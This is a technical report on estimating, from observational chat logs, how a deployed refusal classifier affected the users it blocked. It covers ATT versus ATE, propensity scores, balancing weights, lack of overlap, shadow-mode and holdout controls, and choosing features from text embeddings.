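# Estimating the effect of a deployed AI safety measure on the users who received it, from logs with poor overlap: balancing weights and inverse probability weights

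## The question and the ideas it rests on

A refusal classifier is a model that screens prompts or replies and blocks those it scores as too risky. Suppose an AI provider has run one on its chat service for some months. The logs record which conversations the classifier blocked, which it let through, and whether each user wrote again afterwards. The provider wants to know how blocking affected the users who were blocked. Some of them left, but some of those who left would have done so even if they hadn't been blocked.

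Estimating such an effect from records is a problem in causal inference, a branch of statistics whose worked examples come mostly from medicine and economics. In its medical vocabulary, the safety measure is the "treatment", the treated are the cases that received it (conversations here, users in other studies), and the controls are the cases that did not. With safety measures the two groups tend to differ sharply, because a working classifier selects conversations that are unlike the rest. Few controls then resemble the treated, which makes the most common method of adjusting for the difference fragile.

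An experiment would avoid most of this trouble. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, assigned 599 people to AI systems that never refused, refused rarely or refused often, and compared their satisfaction. The systems refused general-knowledge questions to avoid giving false answers, so nobody in the group that got answers came to harm. To test a refusal classifier this way, a provider would have to deliberately answer a share of the prompts it normally blocks. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, a method for measuring from logs how users react to refusals, gives this as one reason such tests are rare. Companies that build on another firm's model face a further obstacle because they cannot change when the model refuses. For these reasons, logs are often the only data available.

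### Why the raw difference misleads

The obvious estimate is the share of blocked users who wrote again minus the share among everyone else. Kireyev made this comparison for risky prompts sent to Koala-13b, an open chat model, and found that users who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue. Adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompts reduced the gap to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Refusals mostly follow the riskiest prompts, and the people who send those tend to leave early whatever the reply.

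Some invented figures show how large the distortion can be. Let the logs hold 11,000 conversations of two kinds.

| | Blocked | Let through | Users who continue if blocked | Users who continue if let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 100 | 9,900 | 50% | 60% |
| Risky prompts | 900 | 100 | 25% | 30% |

Blocking lowers continuation by 10 percentage points on ordinary prompts and 5 points on risky ones. But 27.5% of blocked users continue, compared with 59.7% of the others, a raw difference of 32.2 points, which is more than three times the effect on either kind of prompt. The riskiness of the prompt is a confounder, a feature that affects both who is treated and the outcome. Real deployments have many confounders, including some that the provider never recorded.

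### Two outcomes for every conversation

The phrase "would have left anyway" can be written in standard notation. Every conversation has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the classifier blocks the conversation, and Y(0) is the outcome if the classifier lets it through. In the running case, each equals 1 if the user writes again and 0 if not. The effect on a single conversation is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because the classifier either blocked the conversation or let it through. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) compares this to a missing data problem. Every row of the log is missing one of the two outcomes, and an analyst can hope to estimate the missing outcomes only on average.

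There are two averages to choose between. Write Z = 1 for a treated case and Z = 0 for a control, and let E stand for the mean. The average treatment effect on the treated is

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1],

the mean difference the measure made to those who received it. The average treatment effect,

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

is the mean difference it would make across treated and controls together. In the invented logs the ATT is −5.5 points, because nine in ten blocked conversations are risky ones with the smaller effect. The ATE is about −9.5 points, because ordinary prompts dominate the traffic.

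How much the two effects differ depends on who gets treated. In *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020) simulated a programme that encourages mothers to breastfeed. They generated both potential outcomes for every mother, so they knew the programme's true effects on the infant's weight at three months. It added an average of 165 grams across all mothers, 153 grams among those who took it up and 185 grams among those who declined it, because the mothers with most to gain were the least inclined to attend. The ATE must fall between the other two figures because it is a weighted average of the effect on the treated and the effect on the controls (*Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies*, 2026).

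Goetghebeur and colleagues say the question should determine whether to estimate the ATE or the ATT. The developers of the programme want the ATE, while a mother who attends cares more about the ATT. For a refusal classifier, the ATE is an odd quantity because it compares a service that blocks every conversation with one that blocks none, and hardly any provider is choosing between those two. The ATT is the effect the current classifier has had on the people it stopped, which is what the provider wanted to know.

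With these definitions the error in the raw comparison has an exact size:

raw difference = ATT + (mean Y(0) of the treated − mean Y(0) of the controls).

The bracket is the selection bias, the difference there would have been between the two groups without the classifier. In the invented logs, 33% of the blocked users would have continued if let through, against 59.7% of the others, so the selection bias is −26.7 points. Adding this to the effect on the blocked users, −5.5 points, gives the raw difference of −32.2 points. The methods in the rest of this report are meant to remove the selection bias.

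### The propensity score

With one confounder that takes two values, an analyst can adjust for it by comparing blocked and unblocked conversations within each row of the table. Real logs describe a conversation by dozens or hundreds of features, and hardly any two conversations agree on all of them. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) showed that adjusting for one number, the propensity score, is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed features. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability that a case with features x is treated.

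This is because treated and control cases with the same score have the same mix of features, much as they would in a randomised trial. In the invented logs, the score is 0.01 for an ordinary prompt and 0.9 for a risky one. A provider that blocks by a known random rule knows its scores, but everyone else has to estimate them from the logs. The matching mix is also guaranteed only for observed features, so e(x) does not account for a confounder missing from x.

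### Four assumptions

Ben-Michael and Keele (2022), in *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated*, write that weighting methods need consistency, no interference, no unmeasured confounding (which they call conditional exchangeability) and overlap.

Consistency means that the outcome in the log is the potential outcome for the treatment the case received. For a blocked conversation the recorded Y is Y(1), and for the rest it is Y(0). This is a substantive assumption because "blocked" may cover several responses, such as a curt line, a long explanation or an offer of help with something safer. When a treatment comes in versions, as Goetghebeur and colleagues point out, the estimate averages over the mix of versions in the data. If a provider later rewrites its refusal message, the earlier estimate may no longer apply.

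The no-interference assumption is that the outcome of one case does not depend on whether other cases were treated. This is doubtful for chat logs when each case is a conversation, because one user may have many conversations. A user whose request is blocked may open a new conversation and try again, and what they do there depends on what happened in the first. Kireyev accounts for repeated users when computing standard errors, but warns that this corrects only the estimate of uncertainty and does not remove the interference.

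The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is probably the hardest of the four to defend for safety logs. It requires that, among cases with the same features x, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. The ATT needs only a weaker version, that treatment is independent of Y(0) among those cases. No test on the logs can establish either version.

The analyst can still ask why the risky controls were not blocked. If it was chance, the assumption is plausible. Kireyev's method relies on such chance, since a chat model that samples its replies will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a near-identical one. But if the 100 risky conversations in the table got through because users had learned to disguise their requests, those users are likely to be persistent. They would continue writing more often than the typical blocked user would have if not blocked, so using them as the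 comparison would overstate how much blocking reduced further writing.

Overlap, which much of the literature calls positivity, means that there are controls with features like those of the treated. For the ATT, it requires e(x) to be below 1 wherever there are treated cases. A lack of overlap is structural when the assignment rule makes comparable controls impossible, as when a classifier blocks everything above a fixed score and that score is one of the features to adjust for. It is practical when comparable controls are possible but rare in the data. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction, between structural and "random" violations, and treats the structural kind as more serious because the effect may then be impossible to identify.

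A lack of overlap sometimes matters little in medicine. Goetghebeur and colleagues remark that if some mothers cannot breastfeed, the effect of breastfeeding among them may be impossible to study, but is also irrelevant. An AI provider likewise cannot study the effect of its classifier on conversations that the classifier always blocks, but those may well be the conversations the provider most wants to know about.

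### Why the ATT needs less than the ATE

The ATT is the mean of Y(1) among the treated minus the mean of Y(0) among the treated. By consistency, the logs already contain the first of these: it is the share of blocked users who wrote again. Only the second is missing. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* recovers it in two steps. Take the treated cases with features x. If there is no unmeasured confounding, their mean Y(0) equals the mean outcome of the controls with the same x, and overlap guarantees that such controls exist. Then average these control means over the features of the treated:

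ATT = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[ E[Y | x, Z = 0] | Z = 1 ].

In the invented logs, the inner means are 60% for ordinary prompts and 30% for risky ones. The treated group is one-tenth ordinary and nine-tenths risky, so the missing average is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%. The treated group's observed average is 27.5%, so the effect on that group is 27.5% − 33% = −5.5 points.

Estimating the ATE also requires the mean Y(1) of the controls. The analyst therefore needs blocked conversations that resemble each kind of unblocked one, so e(x) must be above 0 as well as below 1. If the classifier never blocks ordinary prompts, the ATE cannot be estimated, because nobody has seen what blocking does to users who send them. The ATT is unaffected, because none of the treated conversations involve ordinary prompts, and the unblocked conversations that do are not useful for estimating it.

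This is a real advantage for safety logs, where most of the traffic may have no chance of being blocked, but it applies only to the harmless traffic. For risky traffic, where e(x) approaches 1, estimating the ATT requires controls just as estimating the ATE does, and a good classifier leaves few of them.

### Weighting the controls

Weighting estimates what would have happened to the treated users without the measure by weighting the controls to resemble them. Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues (2021), in *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference*, describe the aim as comparing "like with like". They add that any two groups differ in some respect, so the method depends on a judgement about which differences matter.

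In the invented logs, each of the 100 risky controls gets a weight of nine, so that together they represent the 900 risky conversations that the classifier blocked. Each ordinary control gets a weight of about a hundredth, and each treated conversation keeps a weight of one. The weighted controls then have the same mix of prompts as the treated conversations, and 33% of them continue, which is the figure needed to estimate the ATT.

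To compute inverse probability weights (IPW), the analyst estimates each control's propensity score, which is its chance of treatment, and gives the most weight to controls that were likely to be treated but were not. Balancing weights come directly from an optimisation that makes chosen features of the weighted controls match those of the treated, with a penalty on very large weights.

If the classifier improves so that only five of the 1,000 risky conversations get through, each of those five users stands for 199 blocked ones. If one of the five had made the opposite choice about writing again, the estimated ATT would move by about 18 points. Small errors in the propensity score add to the problem because they change the weights so much. A control with an estimated 99% chance of a block stands for 99 treated cases, while one with an estimated 99.5% chance stands for 199. No set of weights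 can supply the information missing from so few controls. But balancing weights don't depend on a separate model to estimate the propensity score that precisely, which is one reason to hope that they remain reliable at lower levels of overlap than inverse probability weights do.

When weights are this extreme, analysts often change the question and report the effect only among cases that had a reasonable chance of being either treated or untreated. For a refusal classifier, those are the borderline prompts, so the estimate largely leaves out the users it blocked with high confidence. Ben-Michael and Keele asked whether balancing weights let analysts keep the original question, and concluded that in many cases they do, up to a point. Their evidence came from simulated data and from the records of intensive-care patients, whose doctors could disagree about whom to treat. When propensity-based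 weights become extreme, can balancing weights still recover the ATT, and does this hold for safety logs, where a model trained to tell the two groups apart assigns the treatment?

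## Deciding what is compared with what

Before weighting any controls, an analyst has to define the treated group and find untreated cases that could resemble it. A refusal classifier makes both steps harder, because several groups of users could be counted as having "received" it and its blocking rule can leave no comparable controls.

### Covered, flagged and refused traffic

Covered traffic is everything that passes through the classifier. Flagged traffic is the part that the classifier would block. Refused traffic is every conversation in which the user got a refusal, whether from the classifier or from the chat model, which is trained to decline some requests.

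These groups differ greatly in size. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic built to stop people extracting information about weapons of mass destruction from its models. The classifier ran for a month in shadow mode, scoring live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all queries, and the classifier refused none of them in shadow mode. A column name in a log can cause the same confusion. The system's first stage escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that uses more compute, so a column named "flagged" could mark either the 0.05% of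 queries that the whole system flagged or the escalated queries, which are about 110 times as many.

Suppose that blocking lowers the chance that a flagged user writes again by 20 percentage points, and that the classifier changes nothing for anyone else. Treating each query as a separate conversation, the ATT over covered traffic is

0.0005 × (−20) = −0.01 percentage points.

A provider that looked only at this average would probably conclude that the classifier has no effect on its users, even though one in five of the people it blocked left because of it.

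The effect of a refusal is also different, because the chat model would have declined some of the flagged prompts anyway. If it would have declined 200 of every 500, and users react the same way to either kind of refusal, the classifier changed nothing for those 200. An average effect of 20 points over all 500 prompts then comes entirely from the other 300, where it averages 20 × 500/300 ≈ 33 points.

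| Treatment | Treated cases per million conversations | Compared with | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by the classifier | 1,000,000 | No classifier | −0.01 points |
| A block on flagged traffic | 500 | The same flag without a block | −20 points |
| A refusal that replaces an answer | 300 | An answer | −33 points |

If an analyst identifies treated conversations by searching the logs for refusal messages, the treated group will also include conversations that the chat model declined without a flag from the classifier. The resulting ATT is the effect of refusals in general, which may be worth knowing but is not the effect of the classifier.

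A provider that wants to know how blocking affected the people it blocked needs the flagged comparison. Coverage is the right treatment if the classifier also affects people it never flags, for instance by slowing every reply, but measuring its effect takes far more data. Companies that run online experiments often face this problem, and they call a user "triggered" once the user reaches the point where the tested feature would act. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) shows that including untriggered users dilutes the effect and adds noise. Suppose 60% of flagged users continue if they aren't blocked and 40% continue if they are. A trial with 80% power at the 5% significance level needs about 95 flagged conversations in each group, so it has to screen about 190,000 conversations per group, or 380,000 in all. To detect the 0.01-percentage-point effect over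 all covered traffic, it would need about 380 million conversations in each group.

Restricting the comparison to flagged traffic also changes which users the estimated effect describes. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) gives an example with two groups of users in a ratio of 1 to 2. The feature is triggered by 10% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger, so the ratio among triggered users is 1 to 10. Similarly, if a classifier for biological weapons mostly flags biology students, its ATT mostly measures the effect on biology students. Moving the threshold can change the mix of flagged users, and therefore the ATT, even if each user would react to a block in the same way as before.

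### When comparable controls cannot exist

Suppose the classifier blocks every conversation that scores 0.8 or more and allows the rest. The score tracks how risky the prompt is, so it is a confounder and belongs among the features. But then no control conversation has the same score as a treated one, which is the structural lack of overlap described in the previous section.

Neither kind of weight solves this lack of overlap. Inverse probability weights fail because the propensity score is exactly 1 for every treated case, where the formula e(x)/(1−e(x)) divides by zero, and 0 for every control, which therefore gets a weight of zero. Balancing weights fail because every control scores below 0.8, so a weighted average of their scores can't reach the treated average, which is above 0.8, unless some weights are negative. An optimiser that allows some imbalance will still return weights, but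 it will tend to concentrate them on the controls just below the threshold. The estimate then depends on the assumption that conversations scoring 0.79 show what would have happened in those scoring 0.99 without the measure.

Dropping the classifier's score from the features replaces a lack of overlap with unmeasured confounding. The estimated propensity scores may then fall comfortably between 0 and 1, and the treated and control conversations look alike on the remaining features. But the classifier used the full text, and it scored these conversations differently because they differ in ways the remaining features don't capture.

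Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, describe structural lack of overlap as a problem of identifiability and practical lack of overlap as one of estimability. Their example is a small dataset in which one category contains 15 treated people and no untreated ones. The data are consistent with a population where nobody in that category could go untreated, and also with one where each person had a 1% chance of going untreated but the sample happened to include nobody who did. A larger sample, or a model that uses information from neighbouring categories, helps only in the second population. The logs look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to read the classifier's configuration and deployment history to find out which one applies.

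Age rules cause the same problem. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) gives the example of a medical protocol that forbids a treatment above a certain age. Teen modes in chat products instead apply a treatment below a certain age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically gives the teen version to anyone who states an age of 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds that the company defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure. If a rule covered every minor, there would be no untreated minors to compare with.

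The users whom the prediction misclassifies don't make good controls. The minors it misses are the ones whose usage looks like an adult's, and the provider doesn't know who they are. Adults put in teen mode by mistake can verify their age and leave it. They may use the product like teenagers, but they aren't teenagers, and those who bother to verify are probably unusual among adults too. Outsiders can test the product, which measures how its replies changed but not how teenage users behaved as a result. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, draws on more than 4,000 prompts that its testers tried before and after the launch. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk, partly because some protections had worsened.

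No weighting method repairs a structural lack of overlap. The provider has to find flagged traffic that went untreated, or create some.

### Where untreated flagged traffic comes from

If a provider runs the classifier in shadow mode before switching on blocking, the conversations it flags in that period are natural controls for those it flags later. In the notation of *Zero to Hero* (2021), a paper on online experiments, each user has a status S, which equals 1 if assignment to the treatment would lead the user to encounter it. Controls never encounter the treatment, so an analyst ordinarily cannot see which of them have S = 1, but shadow-mode flags identify them. At a flag rate of 0.05%, ten million queries would yield about 5,000 flagged controls.

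The comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changed when blocking began. The provider can hold the classifier version, the threshold and the chat model fixed, but not how users behave. Once people learn that certain requests fail, some give up and others disguise what they want, so the mix of users and requests that get flagged gradually changes, and the first weeks after launch are the safest to use. The analyst should also use only each user's first flag. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states that analyses of triggered users assume treatment does not affect who triggers. First flags come close to satisfying this assumption, but later flags do not, because a block changes what the user types next.

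**Staged rollouts.** In a staged rollout, the controls come from the same weeks as the treated users. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026 and scheduled the European Union for some weeks later. If a provider in that position also ran the model in shadow mode on European accounts, an analyst could compare accounts it placed in teen mode elsewhere with European accounts it would have placed there. The analyst has to assume that the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike, or at least changed in parallel, and different school calendars alone could break that assumption. Randomising within each stage removes the need for this assumption. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) studied a comment filter that Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, released in five waves in 2022. When members first opened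 a thread with a comment the filter could hide, each had an even chance of getting the filter.

**Other surfaces and model versions.** A provider might screen its chat app but not its programming interface, or its newest model but not an older one. The unscreened users provide plenty of controls, but I expect comparisons with them to mislead most often.

People choose which product they use, so developers who use the API differ from app users in ways the logs may not record. If the two groups used different models, the estimate also mixes the effect of the block with the effect of the model. Blocked users may also move to the unscreened product, where they would count as controls.

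A fixed threshold eliminates overlap, but we can still compare conversations just above and just below it. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the classifier blocks conversations scoring 0.81 but not those scoring 0.79, though the two groups are nearly alike. Regression discontinuity estimates the effect from the jump in outcomes at the threshold, assuming nothing else jumps there.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this design to 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold Facebook hid the comment, and above a higher one it deleted the comment and warned the author. The rule was not absolute, since user reports could bring down a comment below the threshold and other systems could spare one above it. The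 researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design:

effect at the threshold = jump in the mean outcome / jump in the share of comments deleted.

If the share of comments deleted rose from 10% to 60% at the threshold and the outcome fell by 3 points, deletion would lower the outcome by 3/0.5 = 6 points for comments whose deletion depended on crossing the threshold.

Among users with no recent violations, deletion reduced comments over the next seven days by 4.6 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.0). Users just below the threshold made about 13. Deletion also reduced the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted by 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15), from about 0.23. Over 28 days, the reduction in rule-breaking was 0.19 and still statistically significant. The reduction in commenting was 2.0, but the interval ran from a fall of 10 to a rise of 6. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude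 that users went back to commenting but broke fewer rules. The evidence on rule-breaking is good, but the 28-day interval for commenting is too wide to rule out that the whole initial drop persisted. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on either outcome. As a check, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the analysis on behaviour from before the scored comment and found no significant jumps at the threshold.

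These effects apply only near the threshold. For a refusal classifier, the same design would estimate the effect on prompts that the classifier only just blocked, whereas the ATT also averages over prompts it blocked with high confidence. The Facebook estimates compare deletion with hiding rather than with leaving the comment alone. Some comments above the threshold escaped deletion, but they can't serve as the missing controls because unrecorded factors determined which ones escaped.

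Chat users can also reword a blocked prompt until it passes, which would fill the region just under the threshold with people who had already been blocked. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues thought it implausible that Facebook users were adjusting their comments to land just under the threshold, and a test of the distribution of scores showed no sign of it. Taking only each user's first conversation near the threshold, as the Facebook study did with comments, removes most of the cases where the user had already been blocked.

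The cleanest controls come from a randomised holdout, a random share of flagged cases left untreated. Every flagged case then has a known propensity score below 1, however high the classifier scored it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a test of a Twitter prompt asking users to reconsider replies that a classifier had flagged as offensive. The researchers randomised 219,052 users, each at their first flagged reply, and half never saw the prompt. Over six weeks, the controls sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies and the treated users 5.80, a reduction of 6.4%. The total number of replies did not change significantly.

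The second Nextdoor trial shows why the point of enrolment matters. Its filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but Grüning and Katsaros found no significant change in how often members visited or how much they wrote. They enrolled members on any visit to the site, so people who would have seen no offensive posts anyway dilute the average effect. Their first trial avoided this dilution by enrolling only members who had reached a filterable comment, but its filter cut views of offensive content by only 12%.

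A holdout can be small, but the estimate is then less precise. Holding out 1% of 5,000 flagged conversations gives 50 controls, and if 60% of them continue, the standard error of that percentage is about 7 percentage points. That is enough to detect an effect of 20 points but not one of 5. For some classifiers even 50 controls is too many, since no provider should answer flagged requests for help with a weapon in order to measure user retention. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that malicious users could exploit the randomisation. Holdouts are easier to justify for milder categories of content.

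Kireyev uses chance variation in a chat model's own refusals, which provides controls for estimating the effect of a refusal but not the effect of a classifier.

### Choices that spoil the comparison

Even with good controls, an analyst can still get a wrong answer by organising the data badly, for example by using conversations rather than users as the unit. A user might be blocked, reword the request in a new conversation and get an answer five minutes later. If conversations are the unit, this user supplies one treated case and one control, and the control exists only because of the block.

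The moderation studies contain direct evidence of such interference. On Twitter, people were most likely to revise or cancel a reply at the first prompt and less likely with each later one, so a fifth prompt is a different treatment from a first. On Facebook, deleting a comment in a short thread reduced later rule-breaking by the other participants as well. Most chats with an AI are private, which limits interference between users, but interference between one user's conversations is hard to avoid, so it is usually better to take the user as the unit and count everything they do after the first flag. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* recommends the same for triggered users, because a feature can affect behaviour on days when it does not trigger.

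This choice makes volume of use a confounder. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, someone who sent 100 queries would have a 5% chance of at least one, and someone who sent 2,000 would have a 63% chance. Heavy users are also more likely to come back whatever happens, so the analyst has to adjust for how much each person used the service before the flag.

Every feature has to be measured before the flag. A conversation's total length does not qualify, because a block often ends the conversation. Matching on it would pair blocked users with people who lost interest after the same number of messages, and the block would appear to do less than it did. Teen mode creates a subtler version of this problem. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists conversation topics, times of day and patterns of use among the signals used to predict age, and notes that an updated prediction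 can move an existing account into teen mode. The restrictions can then alter those same signals, so the analyst needs their values from just before the move.

Follow-up must also start at the same point for both groups. If it starts at the flag for treated users but at the opening message for controls, a user flagged at the twelfth message has already stayed for twelve messages, while the controls include people who left after one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues started follow-up for everyone at the first comment near the threshold. They also excluded the 24-hour suspension that repeat offenders received, since a suspended user cannot post. In the Nextdoor trials, everyone entered on a day when they visited, which produced a spike of activity on that day in both groups. If only the treated users had entered on an active day, the spike would have looked like an effect of the filter. Some measures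 begin partway through a conversation, like the router in OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), which sends sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model. For the controls, follow-up can then start at the message where a router in shadow mode would have switched models.

Outcomes need as much care as features, particularly when the classifier that assigns the treatment also scores the outcome. Katsaros and colleagues counted offensive replies with the same classifier and threshold that triggered the prompt. Users revised 22% of the prompted replies, and a revision that scored below the threshold counted as an improvement even if it was just as insulting. Human annotators had earlier judged 95% of a sample of flagged replies to be toxic. This shows that the flags were mostly right, but not how many offensive replies the classifier missed, or whether it missed more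 of them once people had seen the prompt. The problem is worse for a refusal classifier, because some blocked users deliberately look for wording that it won't flag. It would be safer to use human ratings of a random sample from both groups, or a separate classifier that users have had no chance to learn.

Counts of violations also fall when people write less. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of users after a content removal, divides later moderation actions by the number of posts, because three actions in six posts mean something different from three in 300. A rough calculation of this kind on the seven-day Facebook figures shows that the rate fell by only about a quarter, from 1.8 violations per hundred comments (0.23/13) to 1.3 (0.11/8.4), although the number of violations halved.

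Finally, a blocked user can open another account. The old account then looks inactive, and the new one may enter the logs as a control. In the invented logs from the previous section, 275 of the 1,000 blocked users continued, against an expected 330 without the block, so the ATT was −5.5 points. If 73 of the 725 who seemed to leave had returned under new accounts, 348 would have continued, and the ATT would be +1.8 points. Weighting the controls would not reveal this error, because it is in the treated users' outcomes. A provider can look for it by linking accounts through payment details or devices, where its privacy rules allow, and by checking whether new accounts become more common soon after a block.

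## Choosing features from the logs and checking overlap

After defining the two groups, the analyst chooses the features x to adjust for. Adding features makes unmeasured confounding less likely, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this trade-off for observational studies in general. The trade-off is unusually severe for a refusal classifier, because its decisions are based on the conversation text, which the provider also has. If the features captured all of that text, the analyst could reproduce the classifier's decisions, and no control would resemble a treated case.

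In the invented logs, the classifier blocked 900 of the 1,000 risky conversations, so each has a propensity score of 0.9 when riskiness is the only feature. A finer feature could divide them into 800 explicit requests, all blocked, and 200 ambiguous ones, half of them blocked. The score would then be 1 for explicit requests and 0.5 for ambiguous ones. The analysis with riskiness alone was already using people with ambiguous requests to stand in for people with explicit ones, which is valid only if both groups would have reacted alike to an answer. Dropping the finer feature hides that assumption without removing it, as dropping the classifier's score would.

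### What to include and what to leave out

*Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* recommends including variables that affect the outcome, whether or not they also affect treatment, and choosing them from subject knowledge rather than from correlations in the data. If the outcome is whether a blocked user writes again, five kinds of feature qualify.

- **Prompt content.** The classifier acts on it, and what people are asking for also influences whether they stay.
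- **Risk score.** People who send the riskiest prompts tend to leave early. The score is usable only if some flagged conversations with similar scores went untreated, which a fixed threshold rules out.
- **Earlier behaviour.** This includes how much each person used the service, for the reasons given in the previous section. Past refusals matter too, because someone who has met several may react differently to the next.
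- **Account age.** New users leave more often, and some new accounts belong to people evading an earlier block.
- **Calendar time.** School holidays and model launches change both what people ask and how often they come back.

The analyst can adjust for the calendar week in a staged rollout, but not when the controls come from a shadow-mode period before blocking began. In that case the date determines the treatment, so adjusting for it would leave no overlap. The analyst can still adjust for the day of the week.

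Imai and Nakamura (2025) made similar choices in the closest published analogue, *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*. They estimated how censorship on Weibo, a Chinese social network, affected the users whose posts the censors removed. Censors, like refusal classifiers, respond to the text. Imai and Nakamura adjusted for the content of the post, its date and the user's history of censorship.

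Features only weakly related to the outcome are usually worth keeping. Omitting them can cause bias that outweighs any gain in precision (*Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences*).

The analyst should leave out variables that the treatment may have changed, such as the number of messages after the flag, and variables that affect treatment but not the outcome. For example, a provider might assign users at random to 100 rollout buckets and switch blocking on in 90 of them. The bucket doesn't affect whether a user writes again, so it isn't a confounder. But if the analyst includes it, every treated user gets a propensity score of 1 and every control a score of 0. The data then appear to have no overlap, even though every user had a 90% chance of treatment.

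A server timeout that lets some flagged prompts through creates useful chance variation in who gets treated, and adjusting for it discards that variation. According to *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting*, adjusting for variables that predict only treatment generally increases the variance of the estimate, while adjusting for those that predict only the outcome typically reduces it. Adjusting for treatment-only variables can also magnify the bias from a hidden confounder, because it removes harmless variation in who gets treated and the confounder drives a larger share of what remains.

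A reasonable compromise is to use controls from an earlier period to judge which features predict the outcome, and to fix the list before estimating the effect. Some statisticians prefer to choose features without looking at outcomes at all, so that an analyst can't pick whichever set gives the desired answer. That rule works poorly for safety logs, where many features predict only treatment.

### Why overlap shrinks as features multiply

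Many estimators need strict overlap, which is a stronger condition than a propensity score e(x) below 1. Strict overlap means that e(x) stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η, such as 0.1. The ATT needs only the upper limit, e(x) ≤ 1 − η. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues proved in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) that strict overlap becomes very restrictive as the number of features grows.

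By Bayes' theorem, a cap on e(x) is also a cap on how much more common any combination of features can be among the treated than among the controls. If π is the share of cases that are treated, the largest permitted ratio is

b = [(1 − π)/π] × [(1 − η)/η].

This ratio limits the total distance between the two groups, and all the features have to share that distance. Adapting the proof to the one-sided condition for the ATT gives, for p features,

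average difference in means ≤ √(v(b − 1)/p),

where v is the largest variance, among the controls, of any weighted combination of the features whose squared weights sum to 1.

With groups of equal size and η = 0.1, b is 9. If the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, v is 1. Ten features can then differ between the groups by an average of at most 0.89 standard deviations, 100 features by at most 0.28, and 4,096 features, a common size for a numerical representation of text, by at most 0.04. This limit applies to the population, so collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't relax it.

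The same arithmetic also applies in reverse. Suppose every feature differs between the groups by 0.1 standard deviations, which analysts often treat as negligible. The table assumes independent, normally distributed features and groups of equal size. The AUC is the probability that a random treated case has a higher propensity score than a random control, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

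| Number of features | AUC | Treated cases with e(x) above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 81% |

Real features share information, which weakens the result. When a few underlying factors produce most of the variation, v grows along with p, so the limit need not tighten. D'Amour and colleagues also point out that if treatment depends on the features only through a small summary, overlap in that summary guarantees overlap in all the features. A randomised holdout preserves overlap in this way, because the propensity score of a flagged case stays the same however many features the analyst records, but a deterministic blocking rule does not.

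### Turning text into features

Long prompts are almost never identical, so an analyst can't compare conversations with the same text. Analysts usually use embeddings as features instead. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Adjusting for an embedding removes confounding only if the embedding contains the confounders. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) gives two conditions. The embedding must have at least as many dimensions as the part of the text that causes the confounding, and it must recover that part. A general-purpose embedding might separate chemistry questions from cooking questions without separating a student's chemistry question from a disguised attempt to make a weapon.

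In the Weibo study, Imai and Nakamura used internal representations from large language models as features and found that censored users posted less afterwards and had more of their later posts censored. When they used Sentence-BERT, an older embedding, instead, the estimated effect on later censorship changed sign. They also tried adding the share of 60 sensitive keywords in each post, which a good representation should already capture. In the full sample of 75,324 posts, this changed the estimates based on one of the language models by between 0.7% and 8.4%. The Sentence-BERT estimates changed much more. A provider could repeat this test with topic labels from human reviewers.

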